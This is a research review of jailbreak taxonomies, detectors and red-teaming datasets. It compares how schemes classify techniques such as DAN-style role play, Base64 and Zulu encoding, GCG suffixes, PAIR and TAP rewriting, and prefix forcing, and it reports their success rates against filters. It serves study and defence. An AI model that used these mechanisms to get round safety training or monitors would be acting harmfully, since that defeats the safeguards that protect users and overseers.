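# Can taxonomies of jailbreak techniques keep pace with evolving attacks?

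## What a jailbreak technique is, and what it means for a taxonomy to keep pace

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. Companies that release chatbots train them to decline requests for help with weapons, malware or fraud, and users have looked for ways around that training for years. By early 2023, a website called JailbreakChat was collecting jailbreak prompts and letting visitors vote on which ones worked.

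Researchers have since sorted the methods into taxonomies, which are sets of named categories such as role play, encoding or appeals to authority. People use these categories to decide what goes into test sets and to choose training examples for detectors, and reports on a defence often give its results category by category. The categories become less useful for these purposes if attackers move on to methods that they do not describe. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak defence, describes the space of jailbreaks as open-ended, fast-changing and hard to list in advance.

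### Exploit and payload

Suppose a model's safety training made it refuse to explain how to fold a paper aeroplane. A user writes a paragraph that casts the model as a flight instructor in a novel, then asks how to fold one. If the model answers, the prompt is a jailbreak. The question about folding is the payload, the part that states the harmful request. The paragraph about the novel is the exploit, the part meant to make the model comply, whatever the payload. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) represents a malicious prompt as an exploit joined to a payload.

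The user can reuse the exploit by keeping the novel and asking about paper boats instead. A technique (here, role play) is a reusable way of building an exploit, and a category is a named group of techniques.

The exploit and the payload can't always be separated this cleanly. If the user writes the question in a cipher, the same words serve as both. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", gives a formal definition that covers both cases. It defines a jailbreak as a transformed version, T(P), of a harmful prompt P that the model would normally refuse. The attack succeeds if the response fulfils the request in P. The judge compares the response with P rather than T(P), because the transformation may have changed the wording too much for a comparison with T(P) to work. Under this definition, an exploit wrapped around a harmless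 question is not a jailbreak.

### Techniques, harms, search methods and prompt injection

A harm category, such as cybercrime or self-harm, is what the attacker wants, and a technique is how the attacker tries to get it. The two vary independently. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 systems that screen language-model traffic, relies on this independence in its jailbreak dataset. It applies a range of techniques to each of 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests, so the same request appears encoded, translated into a less common language and placed inside an invented scenario.

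Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guarding the Guardrails* that many deployed filters sort only by harm. They argue that harm labels do little to help a detector in a long conversation where every early turn looks innocent and the harmful request comes late.

The algorithm that generates a prompt is also distinct from the technique the prompt uses. Some attackers write prompts by hand, while others run a program that tries many variations against a target model and keeps whatever works, which may be a string of nonsense characters. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection that presents a taxonomy called PIAtlas, classifies that string by its form, as a meaningless sequence, and does not classify the program that found it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, decides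 which methods to include by whether they use feedback from the target. It includes methods in which a language model rewrites a prompt once without seeing the target's answer, which it counts as static, and excludes searches, in which a program keeps adjusting the prompt in response to the answers.

Some researchers mix techniques with algorithms when they categorize jailbreaks. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on twelve "families" of jailbreak. Two are named after algorithms in which one language model refines prompts against another. Three more contain persuasive rewrites and differ only in which model wrote them. A detector's low score on one of the algorithm families is hard to attribute to a particular technique, because the algorithm's output could contain several.

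Prompt injection is the term most often confused with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's safety training, and a prompt injection as untrusted text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Making a translation tool write computer code is therefore a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because models are not trained to refuse to write code. A role-play trick sent directly to a model, outside any application, is only a jailbreak, since there are no instructions to override.

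*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) draws the boundary differently. It defines injection as the step that gets the attacker's text into the model's context, and jailbreaking as the later step that frees the model from its constraints, including rules set by the application. Under either definition, the two overlap a good deal in practice. Personas, bans on refusing and nonsense strings all came out of jailbreak research and also appear in injections. Evidence about injections is therefore relevant to jailbreaks that use the same constructions, and should carry less weight for other jailbreaks.

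### Detectors and how to score them

A detector flags jailbreaks by examining the prompt, the model's internal activity or its response. The simplest kind, a prompt classifier, is usually a smaller model trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless prompts. It can stop an attack before the main model answers, and its owners can retrain it much more often than the main model.

A monitor of internal activity reads the numbers that the main model computes while it processes text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is little more than a weighted sum of those numbers. Because the model already computes them, the probe adds almost no computation. Probes can be brittle, though. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones.

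A response classifier checks the model's answer, so it can work without information about the exploit. But it also flags harmful answers that no jailbreak produced, and it can miss a harmful answer whose meaning depends on the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this second problem at Anthropic, where attackers got models to answer in riddles or with innocuous names for chemicals. The researchers switched to a classifier that evaluates the answer together with the prompt, and later put a linear probe in front of it to screen all traffic with little compute.

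The remaining option is to prompt a general model, such as GPT or Claude, to act as judge. Waibl and colleagues found that on three of four jailbreak datasets, the median general model detected more attacks than the median specialised system. The general models also had a lower median false-alarm rate, but they were slower, and the closed frontier models cost ten to a hundred times as much.

Most detectors output a score and flag an input when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. To aim for an FPR of 1%, a developer scores a collection of harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that 1% of their scores exceed it.

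Because attacks are rare, small differences in FPR matter a great deal. Take a service that receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks.

| TPR | FPR | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 33.4% |

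At a false-positive rate of 1%, eleven in twelve flags are false, and raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change that. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% makes nearly half the flags correct. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about computer intrusions and concluded that the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits a detector's usefulness.

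The last column of the table is the detector's precision. With π for the share of inputs that are attacks, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give it as

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The attack share of one in a thousand is an assumption. Real services rarely know theirs, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of shares. FPRs are easier to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chats, and their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic. An earlier version had refused 0.38%, which they say limited its use. An FPR of 1% is therefore high for a large service.

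The table includes the bottom row because a stricter threshold also detects fewer attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors of internal activity on four models. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the best result was an average true positive rate of 41.6% across the twelve families. It came from a linear probe that had averaged 68.3% at a 5% target.

Many papers summarise a detector by its AUROC, a single number that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still catch almost no attacks when it is allowed to flag only a few harmless prompts. Suppose 6% of harmless prompts score above every attack and the other 94% score below every attack. The AUROC is then 0.94, but a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless prompts is higher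 than every attack's score, so the detector catches none of them.

Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar case. They tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's internal activity with that of harmless and harmful reference prompts, against an attack that adds a machine-found suffix to a template. On Meta's Llama-2 model, the detector's AUROC was 0.942. It caught 11% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at a rate of 7.6%.

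The threshold can also produce a higher FPR in deployment than in testing. When the same researchers set MTK's threshold for a 5% FPR on a curated set of instructions, the FPR on real users' prompts was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. A TPR means little without the corresponding FPR, which should be measured on traffic like the service's own.

### Three meanings of keeping pace

A taxonomy could keep pace with attacks through placement, meaning that each new attack fits an existing category. PIAtlas has done well on a version of this test. Damianakis and Psounis went through 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a class beyond their six. But other researchers had already described those categories, and placing them is easier than placing new attacks. Placement is also easy if the categories are broad enough. In PIAtlas, any injection that passes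 none of the tests for the other classes goes into the class for manipulating instructions, so every injection fits somewhere.

For a taxonomy to be predictive, an attack's category should also tell a defender which defences will catch it. PIAtlas is meant to do this too, and lists a type of countermeasure for each class, such as decoding text before inspection for attacks that disguise their wording. But a detector can miss an attack that is easy to classify. Tehabsim and colleagues describe two of their twelve families as suffix-based. On Llama-3, with a target false-positive rate of 5%, the MTK detector caught 95% of one and 0.2% of the other. On a Mistral model, it caught 88% and 100% respectively. Knowing that an attack was suffix-based would have told a defender of Llama-3 very little about whether MTK would catch it. Finer categories or a different detector might have made the prediction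 better, so any claim about prediction has to specify the categories and the detector.

A taxonomy is timely if its maintainers revise it before a new technique spreads, but caution can slow them down. PIAtlas admits a new class only if, among other conditions, the construction recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents. This requirement keeps out one-off curiosities, but it delays a new class until the attack has been around for a little while. New techniques within an existing class do not have to meet it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, kept the previous release's taxonomy unchanged, which makes scores easier to compare between releases but risks missing techniques that appeared in between.

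### The argument to test

The case that taxonomies can keep pace, in a sense useful to defenders, comes down to three premises:

1. Most new attacks belong to known categories or combine them.
2. Detectors trained on known categories catch such attacks.
3. Researchers notice attacks that are new in kind and add them to the taxonomy soon enough.

The disagreement over whether new attacks are mostly old ones in new wording is partly about whether to count prompts or the mechanisms behind them. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a sequence of 50 tokens, the word fragments that models read, can take around 10^250 forms, which is too many to list. But they expect there to be comparatively few ways of building a prompt. Timm and colleagues made a similar assumption when they assembled their test attacks. They expected exact copies of public prompts to fail because providers patch those, so they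 kept the mechanism and wrote a new prompt around it. *DoubtProbe* stresses that attacks found by search follow no fixed template and vary widely on the surface. These descriptions can both be true, and the first premise depends on whether the number of mechanisms keeps growing, rather than the number of wordings.

Whether detectors work on such attacks is a separate question that has to be tested. Piet and colleagues compare jailbreak detectors to antivirus software, which should stop known attacks and "hopefully" new ones. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduced MTK, gives the steady arrival of new attacks as a reason to build detectors that generalise. Researchers can check this directly with a held-out-category test, training a detector without one category of attack and then testing it on that category.

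The word "most" in the first premise leaves room for a detector that misses every attack of a new kind. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 attacks in the worked example belong to known categories, and the detector flags 90% of those but none of the 50 that are new in kind. Its overall TPR is still 85.5%, but everyone who uses the new technique gets past it every time, and other attackers can copy the exploit if it works with any payload. The damage depends on how quickly the technique spreads compared with how quickly someone notices it, so "soon enough" in the third premise has to mean before the technique spreads widely.

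## What the published taxonomies sort by

Whether a new attack fits a known category depends on the taxonomy. Published taxonomies have from two to several dozen categories, and they differ largely because they sort different things.

The prompt that casts the model as a flight instructor in a novel can be given four correct labels, none of which follows from the others. A researcher who sorts by cause would file it under the weakness in safety training that let it work. One who sorts by wording would call it role play, and one who sorts by how prompts are produced would put it with those that people write by hand. One who sorts by access would call it a black-box attack, because the attacker needs only the model's answers, while a white-box attack also needs the model's internal numbers.

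### Sorting by cause

The oldest cause-based scheme still in wide use comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which divides attacks into two categories. In "competing objectives", the prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions and continue text against its training to refuse, for instance by imposing harmless-looking style rules that make it hard to refuse. In "mismatched generalisation", the prompt takes a form that the model learned to read during pretraining, its first and broadest stage of training, but that safety training did not cover. The paper's main example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, the June 2026 paper that introduced the MTK detector, still divides attacks this way.

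*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) keeps both causes and redefines them as regions of text. Pretraining covers a very large region, and safety training covers a much smaller one inside it. Mismatched generalisation happens in the part that safety training doesn't cover. Competing objectives arise where a response would be both helpful and harmful. The taxonomy adds a third cause, lack of robustness, which applies where safety training covered the harmful material but with too few examples, so a small change in wording can turn a refusal into an answer. A fourth category holds attacks that mix causes.

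Zhou, Sun and Meng (2026), in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, start from the stage at which the weakness arises. Two of their four types come from training:

- Out-of-distribution attacks use languages or formats that are rare in the training data.
- Implicit-pattern attacks exploit human habits that the model picked up from text, such as deferring to authority.

The other two come from the way a model processes a prompt and writes its answer:

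- Attention-dilution attacks surround the request with so much other material that the model gives it little weight.
- Prefix-dependency attacks exploit the fact that a model writes one token at a time and rarely goes back, so an agreeable opening tends to lead to an agreeable answer.

Zhou and colleagues also record four practical features of each attack: how it queries the target, whether its text reads naturally, which models the attacker needs access to, and what the attack uses a language model to do.

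### Sorting by wording

The early schemes of this kind came from collections of real prompts. Liu and colleagues (2023) sorted 78 jailbreaks into ten patterns under three types: pretending, attention shifting, and privilege escalation (claiming special authority over the model). Schulhoff and colleagues (2023) listed 29 techniques after running HackAPrompt, a public competition that drew more than 600,000 prompts. Yu and colleagues (2024) grouped 448 handwritten prompts into five categories and ten patterns.

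Giarrusso and colleagues merged much of this work into a three-level hierarchy that cross-references the older names. Its seven families are impersonation and fictional scenarios, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation, goal conflict, and data poisoning. The name "data poisoning" is misleading because the attacker corrupts the conversation, through false premises or gradual escalation, and not the training data. The researchers counted 50 strategies in their October 2025 abstract but gave no total in the abstract of the July 2026 version.

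The scheme describes its families as mechanisms, and two of them correspond to the causes in *Jailbroken*. Goal conflict corresponds to competing objectives, and encoding to mismatched generalisation. But annotators assign the labels by reading what the attacker wrote, so in practice the scheme sorts mostly by wording.

### Sorting by production and access

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, look first at whether an attack changes the question at all. If it only changes the settings that control how the model picks its words, it goes into a generation-parameter category. The other five categories depend on where the prompt came from:

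- Human-based attacks use prompts that people posted online.
- Obfuscation-based attacks translate, encode or reword the request.
- Heuristic-based attacks use a program to mutate prompts, usually starting from human-written ones, which are called seeds.
- Feedback-based attacks adjust the prompt in response to signals from the target, such as a score for its last answer.
- Fine-tuning-based attacks train a separate model to write the prompts.

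*JailMeter* (2026) has similar categories, such as "manual" and "generation-based".

Papers more often use the attacker's access to the model as a column in a comparison than as the basis of a taxonomy, although a 2024 survey by Yi and colleagues does divide attacks into black-box and white-box. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related division between attacks that search over individual tokens and attacks that work on the meaning of the whole prompt. Many token searches use gradients, which show how changing each token would affect the answer, and an attacker needs the model's weights to compute them. A company that keeps its weights private therefore prevents direct gradient searches on its model, but strings found on one model often work on others.

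The survey of jailbreak robustness by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorts 34 attacks into seven types by their "dominant" mechanism. The types mix several sorting principles. One type is defined by access to the model's internal signals, and another by its starting material, complete prompts that the attack then varies. The other five are small edits to the text, attacks written by a language model, persuasion and similar strategies, conversations over several turns, and flaws in particular models. If a language model writes a persuasive attack that takes several turns, the attack fits three types, and someone has to decide which mechanism is dominant. The survey also lists access, use of feedback and several other features separately for each attack, so readers can regroup the attacks.

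Some "attack categories" describe the type of harm requested rather than the technique used. For example, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) label jailbreak prompts with 14 classes of cyberattack, such as phishing.

### The schemes side by side

The last column has a dash for Liu, Schulhoff and Yu because their details come from later surveys, which do not give the original labelling rules.

| Scheme | Date | Sorts by | Categories | Source data | Several labels? |
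|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 2023 | Cause | 2 | Analysis of how developers train models, plus known jailbreaks | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | 2023 | Wording | 3 types, 10 patterns | 78 jailbreaks | – |
| Schulhoff and colleagues | 2023 | Wording | 29 techniques | 600,000+ competition prompts | – |
| Yu and colleagues | 2024 | Wording | 5 categories, 10 patterns | 448 prompts | – |
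| Peláez-González and colleagues | April 2025 | Cause | 4, one of them "mixed" | Published attacks | No, but "mixed" attacks list their causes |
| Chu and colleagues | July 2025 | Production | 6 | 17 published attacks | No |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | October 2025 | Mostly wording | 7 families, 50 strategies | Earlier taxonomies and 1,364 conversations | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | May 2026 | "Dominant mechanism" | 7 | 34 published attacks | No |
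| Zhou and colleagues | 2026 | Cause, plus practical features | 4 types, 4 features | 43 methods from 36 papers | Yes |

If a taxonomy allows only one label per attack, an encoded request inside a role play is recorded as either encoding or role play, but not both. A separate category for combinations, such as "hybrid" in *JailBound* (2026), leaves the attack out of both counts unless someone also records its parts.

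Allowing several labels per method keeps information that a single label would lose, but the labels can then fail to distinguish methods from one another. In Zhou and colleagues' table of 43 methods, 31 have labels from more than one of the four types, and two have labels from all four. One type, implicit pattern, applies to 34 methods, including GCG, a search that produces strings of nonsense. GCG is an odd fit because they define the type by its resemblance to human behaviour.

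### Where role play lands

Role play shows how much the choice of sorting principle matters. The best-known example is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a prompt that tells the model to play a character with no restrictions. People wrote and shared many versions of it, but programs can produce the same kind of prompt. GPTFuzzer mutates human-written jailbreaks, and PAIR has one language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt in response to another model's answers. The table applies each scheme's rules to a persona prompt written by a person, one mutated by GPTFuzzer and one rewritten by PAIR.

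| Scheme | A person wrote it | GPTFuzzer mutated it | PAIR wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Impersonation | Impersonation | Impersonation |
| Chu and colleagues | Human-based | Heuristic-based | Feedback-based |
| Xu and colleagues | Strategy-based | Template-based | LLM-based |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Competing objectives | Lack of robustness | Competing objectives |
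| Zhou and colleagues | Implicit pattern, attention dilution | Implicit pattern, attention dilution | Implicit pattern, attention dilution |

In the second and third rows, the category depends on how the prompt was produced, even if the wording stays almost the same. A prompt classifier's only input is the wording, so it can't be expected to learn these categories except through any traces the production method leaves in the text. These categories also don't record the persona. A success rate for heuristic-based attacks doesn't measure how well role play in particular works, because the category can include any wording that the program started from.

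Neither wording nor cause easily explains the fourth row. Peláez-González and colleagues put PAIR under competing objectives but TAP, a close relative that explores a tree of rewrites, under lack of robustness. The production-based schemes group the two together.

Converting between categories based on causes and categories based on wording loses information in both directions. Wei and colleagues attribute DAN to competing objectives, because it gives dense instructions for playing the character and also dictates how answers begin. Giarrusso and colleagues describe the same prompt as a combination of fictional framing and elements of goal conflict, which belong to different families. A count of competing-objectives attacks therefore can't be converted into a count of role plays. Mismatched generalisation has the same problem, because it includes both encoded text and prompts that bury the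 request among distracting instructions. The seven-family scheme puts prompts with distracting instructions under cognitive overload.

Even schemes that sort by wording divide the techniques differently. *JailBound* puts role play in a "scenario nesting" category along with educational and administrative pretexts. Giarrusso and colleagues give role play, fiction and benign pretexts separate labels within one family. They match that family to "pretending" in Liu's scheme and to categories that two other groups call "virtualization" and "cognitive hacking". Some of their finer matches, such as the one with Yu's "joking pretext", are only partial. Someone merging datasets with these labels could safely convert fine labels to coarse ones, but would have to reread the prompts to convert coarse labels to fine ones.

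### Do the categories predict which attacks survive?

Chu and colleagues provide the most direct test. They ran their 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. They also measured success under eight defences, first one at a time and then all together. The defences included Prompt Guard, a small Meta model that flags jailbreak prompts, and three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's content classifier. The table shows success rates, averaged over the models, for the 16 attacks for which they report results under defences.

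| Category | Attack | Uses human-written jailbreaks? | No defence | Prompt Guard | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-based | AIM | Yes | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| | Devmoderanti | Yes | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| | Devmode v2 | Yes | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Heuristic-based | AutoDAN | Yes | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| | GPTFuzzer | Yes | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| | LAA | Yes | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning-based | MasterKey | Yes | 56% | 0% | 0% |
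| | AdvPrompter | No | 34% | 29% | 4% |
| Obfuscation-based | Base64 | No | 16% | 16% | 2% |
| | Combination | No | 28% | 28% | 6% |
| | Zulu | No | 30% | 29% | 4% |
| | DrAttack | No | 63% | 57% | 36% |
| Feedback-based | GCG | No | 57% | 12% | 2% |
| | COLD | No | 45% | 39% | 17% |
| | PAIR | No | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| | TAP | No | 65% | 59% | 19% |

Two categories predict the outcome well. The success rate of every human-based and heuristic-based attack fell to 0% under the combined defences, including that of LAA, the strongest attack without defences. Feedback-based attacks still succeeded about 14% of the time on average. The average for obfuscation was close, at 12%, but three-quarters of that figure comes from DrAttack, which replaces parts of the request with harmless-looking synonyms. Success rates also differed widely within another category, where GCG succeeded 2% of the time and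 TAP 19%.

The third column separates the results more cleanly than the categories do. All seven attacks that use human-written jailbreaks, either directly or as seeds, fell to 0%, while the other nine kept between 2% and 36%. Prompt Guard stopped MasterKey completely but barely affected AdvPrompter, though both are in the same category. Chu and colleagues think seed-based prompts are easy to catch because they resemble one another and differ from ordinary requests. If so, the production method mattered because it determined how familiar the text was, and familiar text was easier for the defences to catch.

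Wording also explains why a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, cut GCG's success rate from 57% to 9% but left PAIR's at 64%. GCG produces nonsense, while PAIR produces fluent English. A scheme that sorts by use of feedback puts the two attacks together, although sorting by wording would have separated them.

These numbers have several limitations. The models answered 42% of the forbidden questions with no jailbreak, so some of the "successes" needed no exploit. That share ranged from 3% for illegal activities to 94% for questions about disclosing the use of AI. Four of the attacks ran only on the five smaller open models, which makes their averages hard to compare with the rest. The researchers scored the defences on attacks alone, by success rate and bypass rate. The results therefore leave out a very important measure for a combination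 of eight filters, which is how many harmless prompts they would block together.

Results also varied by model. AIM, a persona prompt, succeeded every time on DeepSeek-V3 and never on Llama 3. Llama 3 answered 39% of the same questions without the prompt, so AIM itself seems to have triggered refusals.

Zhou and colleagues tested prediction differently, by classifying one attack published after they had finished collecting papers. Their scheme labelled it a mixture of three of the four types. One of these, search-based implicit pattern, correlates with repeated queries in their data (0.57), and the new attack did use repeated queries. This is weak support, because it is a single case and an attack that searches for a good prompt will usually need several queries anyway. The exercise also doesn't show which detectors would catch the attack.

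### What causes would add, and whether anyone has shown them

A scheme based on causes could still be useful, because it can cover wordings nobody has used yet. If encoded requests succeed because safety training left out unusual formats, a format invented tomorrow belongs to the same category and calls for the same remedy, which is broader safety training. A list of known encodings would not include the new format or suggest a remedy. Knowing the cause can also rule out remedies. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't resolve competing objectives, because the conflict is in what developers train the model to do. Zhou and colleagues match each of their types to defences, such as splitting up long inputs to counter attention dilution, but they present this as a sketch and do not test it.

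This depends on the causes being real, and the evidence for that is incomplete. Wei and colleagues called their two causes a hypothesis and tested it in two ways. First, they used it to design new attacks, which succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests they tried against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety tests. Second, they altered the attacks to see which parts mattered. One attack asked the model to begin its answer with a particular opening, and it stopped working on GPT-4 when they changed that opening to a plain greeting. Another gave the model rules to follow, and when they reversed the rules to invite refusal, it produced no harmful answers to any prompt in the set.

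These changes show that the specific instructions made the attacks succeed, but not that a conflict between training objectives is the reason, because the researchers could only send prompts to finished models. An idea can also lead people to effective attacks without correctly explaining why they work.

If mismatched generalisation is right, an unusual language or encoding should work only on models capable enough to read it. In tests by Chu and colleagues, Base64 succeeded 49% of the time on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 and at most 15% of the time on the other seven models, as expected. But DeepSeek-V3 also answered 49% of the questions when they were asked in plain English, so the encoding may not have helped the attacker there. The Zulu results are better evidence, because translating the questions into Zulu raised GPT-4's rate from 38% to 76%. This suggests that the model could read the language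 and that its safety training carried over poorly.

A decisive test would train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their safety data includes encoded requests, then check whether including them stops only encoded attacks. None of the taxonomies reports such an experiment. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* trains a model to refuse even after it has begun an unsafe answer, and to unlearn harmful knowledge. The resulting models resisted a wide range of jailbreaks better, which fits the idea that an agreeable opening makes a model more likely to comply. However, the two changes were made together, so the overall gain does not isolate the effect of either. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, present a combined attack as support for mismatched generalisation, but they tested one model on 70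 prompts and their result fits other explanations too.

Some later papers are less cautious than the original. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) states as fact that jailbreaks stem from the two failure modes, whereas Peláez-González and colleagues still call this explanation a prominent hypothesis and say that the reasons for failure are poorly understood.

The cause-based schemes also disagree about attacks that look very similar. When a prompt asks the model to open its answer agreeably, *Jailbroken* attributes the attack's success to competing objectives, while Zhou and colleagues attribute it to prefix dependency, a property of how models generate text. If the attacker can write the opening directly into the model's answer, Peláez-González and colleagues classify the attack as mismatched generalisation. More than one of these explanations could be true at once, but they suggest different fixes.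 Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some quantities in their definitions, including a model's ability to correct itself partway through an answer, cannot yet be measured, and that nobody has a principled way to divide an attack's success among several mechanisms.

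## What the red-teaming datasets contain

Taxonomies that sort jailbreaks by wording start from a collection of prompts, so their categories depend on where the collector looked. Prompts from different sources may differ a lot because their writers have different goals and constraints. Someone who posts a jailbreak on a forum usually wants others to reuse it, while someone in a jailbreaking competition wants points. A red-teamer, who attacks a model to find its weaknesses, may have half an hour to get one particular answer.

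Researchers repeatedly use five collections from 2023 and 2024. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gathered prompts from forums and prompt-sharing websites into a set that others call JailbreakHub. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) published the entries to the HackAPrompt competition. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) released conversations by professional red-teamers as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, or MHJ. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) instead compiled lists of payloads, to which a tester adds exploits.

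| Dataset | Date | Size | Source of the exploits | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakHub | December 2022 to December 2023 | 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts | Users of Reddit, Discord and prompt websites | Jailbreak or not; 131 groups of similar texts |
| HackAPrompt | 2023 | About 602,000 prompts | More than 2,800 competitors | 29 techniques, applied to a sample of 1,000 |
| MHJ | August 2024 | 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations | Professional red-teamers | 7 categories of technique |
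| HarmBench | February 2024 | 510 payloads | 18 attack methods | 7 harm categories, 4 formats |
| JailbreakBench | April 2024 | 100 harmful payloads, 100 harmless requests | A few published attacks and JailbreakChat | 10 harm categories |

All five datasets are now historical records. The competitors attacked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Google's Flan-T5, and the red-teamers attacked versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. Some of the prompts stopped working reliably while researchers were still collecting them. When Shen and colleagues tried 55 of theirs on the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, 39 worked less than 10% of the time. The datasets can't show which techniques work on the models of late 2026, but people still use them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) presents HarmBench as a standard benchmark.

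### Prompts from forums

Shen and colleagues mostly relied on users' own tags to decide which prompts were jailbreaks, and they also counted every prompt on JailbreakChat as one. As a check, three people labelled 400 random prompts and agreed almost perfectly with one another, but their agreement doesn't measure how often the tags were right.

The researchers measured how many single-character changes it would take to turn one prompt into another, linked the prompts that were similar enough, and ran a clustering algorithm on the resulting network. This produced 131 groups. Most contain fewer than nine prompts, and the researchers named only the 11 largest. Because the method compares spelling, it mainly finds copies and light edits of one text. If two people wrote the same kind of role play from scratch, their prompts would probably end up in different groups. "DAN" is among the top keywords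 of four of the 11 named groups, so the 131 groups probably represent far fewer techniques.

The mix also depends on the platform. Two of the named groups appeared only on FlowGPT, a website for sharing prompts. Another, "Anarchy", took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because the people sharing it had asked others to keep it off public platforms. A taxonomy built from Reddit alone would have missed it during those 142 days.

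Piet and colleagues audited JailbreakHub because they needed exploits that work with any payload for their time-stamped benchmark. They started from 3,219 entries marked as jailbreaks and removed duplicates, which left 2,674. They then sorted these in three steps:

- Keyword searches removed 1,036 single-purpose role plays, often long stories meant to draw out explicit content. All of them came from FlowGPT.
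- A search for stock phrases picked out 318 likely reusable jailbreaks, and the researchers confirmed 223 of these by hand.
- They read the remaining 1,320 entries and kept 643 exploits without a payload and 72 with one.

The steps add up to 938 usable jailbreaks, or 35% of the deduplicated entries, which matches the total in the paper's diagram. The text gives 900, or 34%, which may be rounded.

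Users had not necessarily mislabelled the other two-thirds. A role play written for one payload can still be a jailbreak, and Shen and colleagues had not designed the set for training detectors. But the discarded entries also included harmful requests with no exploit, harmless prompts, and notes on how to use a prompt. The starting count is more than double the 1,405 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues reported, so the one-third figure may not apply to their total.

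In the audit, role plays from one website, FlowGPT, made up 39% of the deduplicated entries. This matters for taxonomies because a researcher who counted categories in the raw data would conclude that role play dominates jailbreaking, when much of that share reflects what FlowGPT's users wanted to read.

### Prompts from a competition

In each of HackAPrompt's ten challenges, competitors added text to an application's prompt, such as one that tells the model to translate a sentence, and tried to make the model print a fixed harmless phrase or reveal a hidden key. None of the challenges required harmful content, so most of the entries are prompt injections and not jailbreaks. Schulhoff and colleagues suggest that someone who can force a model to print an arbitrary phrase may also be able to force it to print toxic text. The competition didn't test this, and safety training would make a model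 more likely to refuse to print toxic text than a harmless phrase.

The scoring rules influenced which techniques competitors invented. A solution earned more points for a harder challenge and fewer for a longer prompt, and solutions on ChatGPT counted double. ChatGPT tended to keep writing after the target phrase, which made the attempt fail. One team padded its prompt with thousands of tokens so that the model had room for only a very short answer. The padding lowered the team's score, but the doubling for ChatGPT made it worthwhile. Another challenge put a backslash before every character, which broke up English words, so competitors wrote in Chinese, where a single character carries more meaning. People posting on forums had little reason to come up with either trick.

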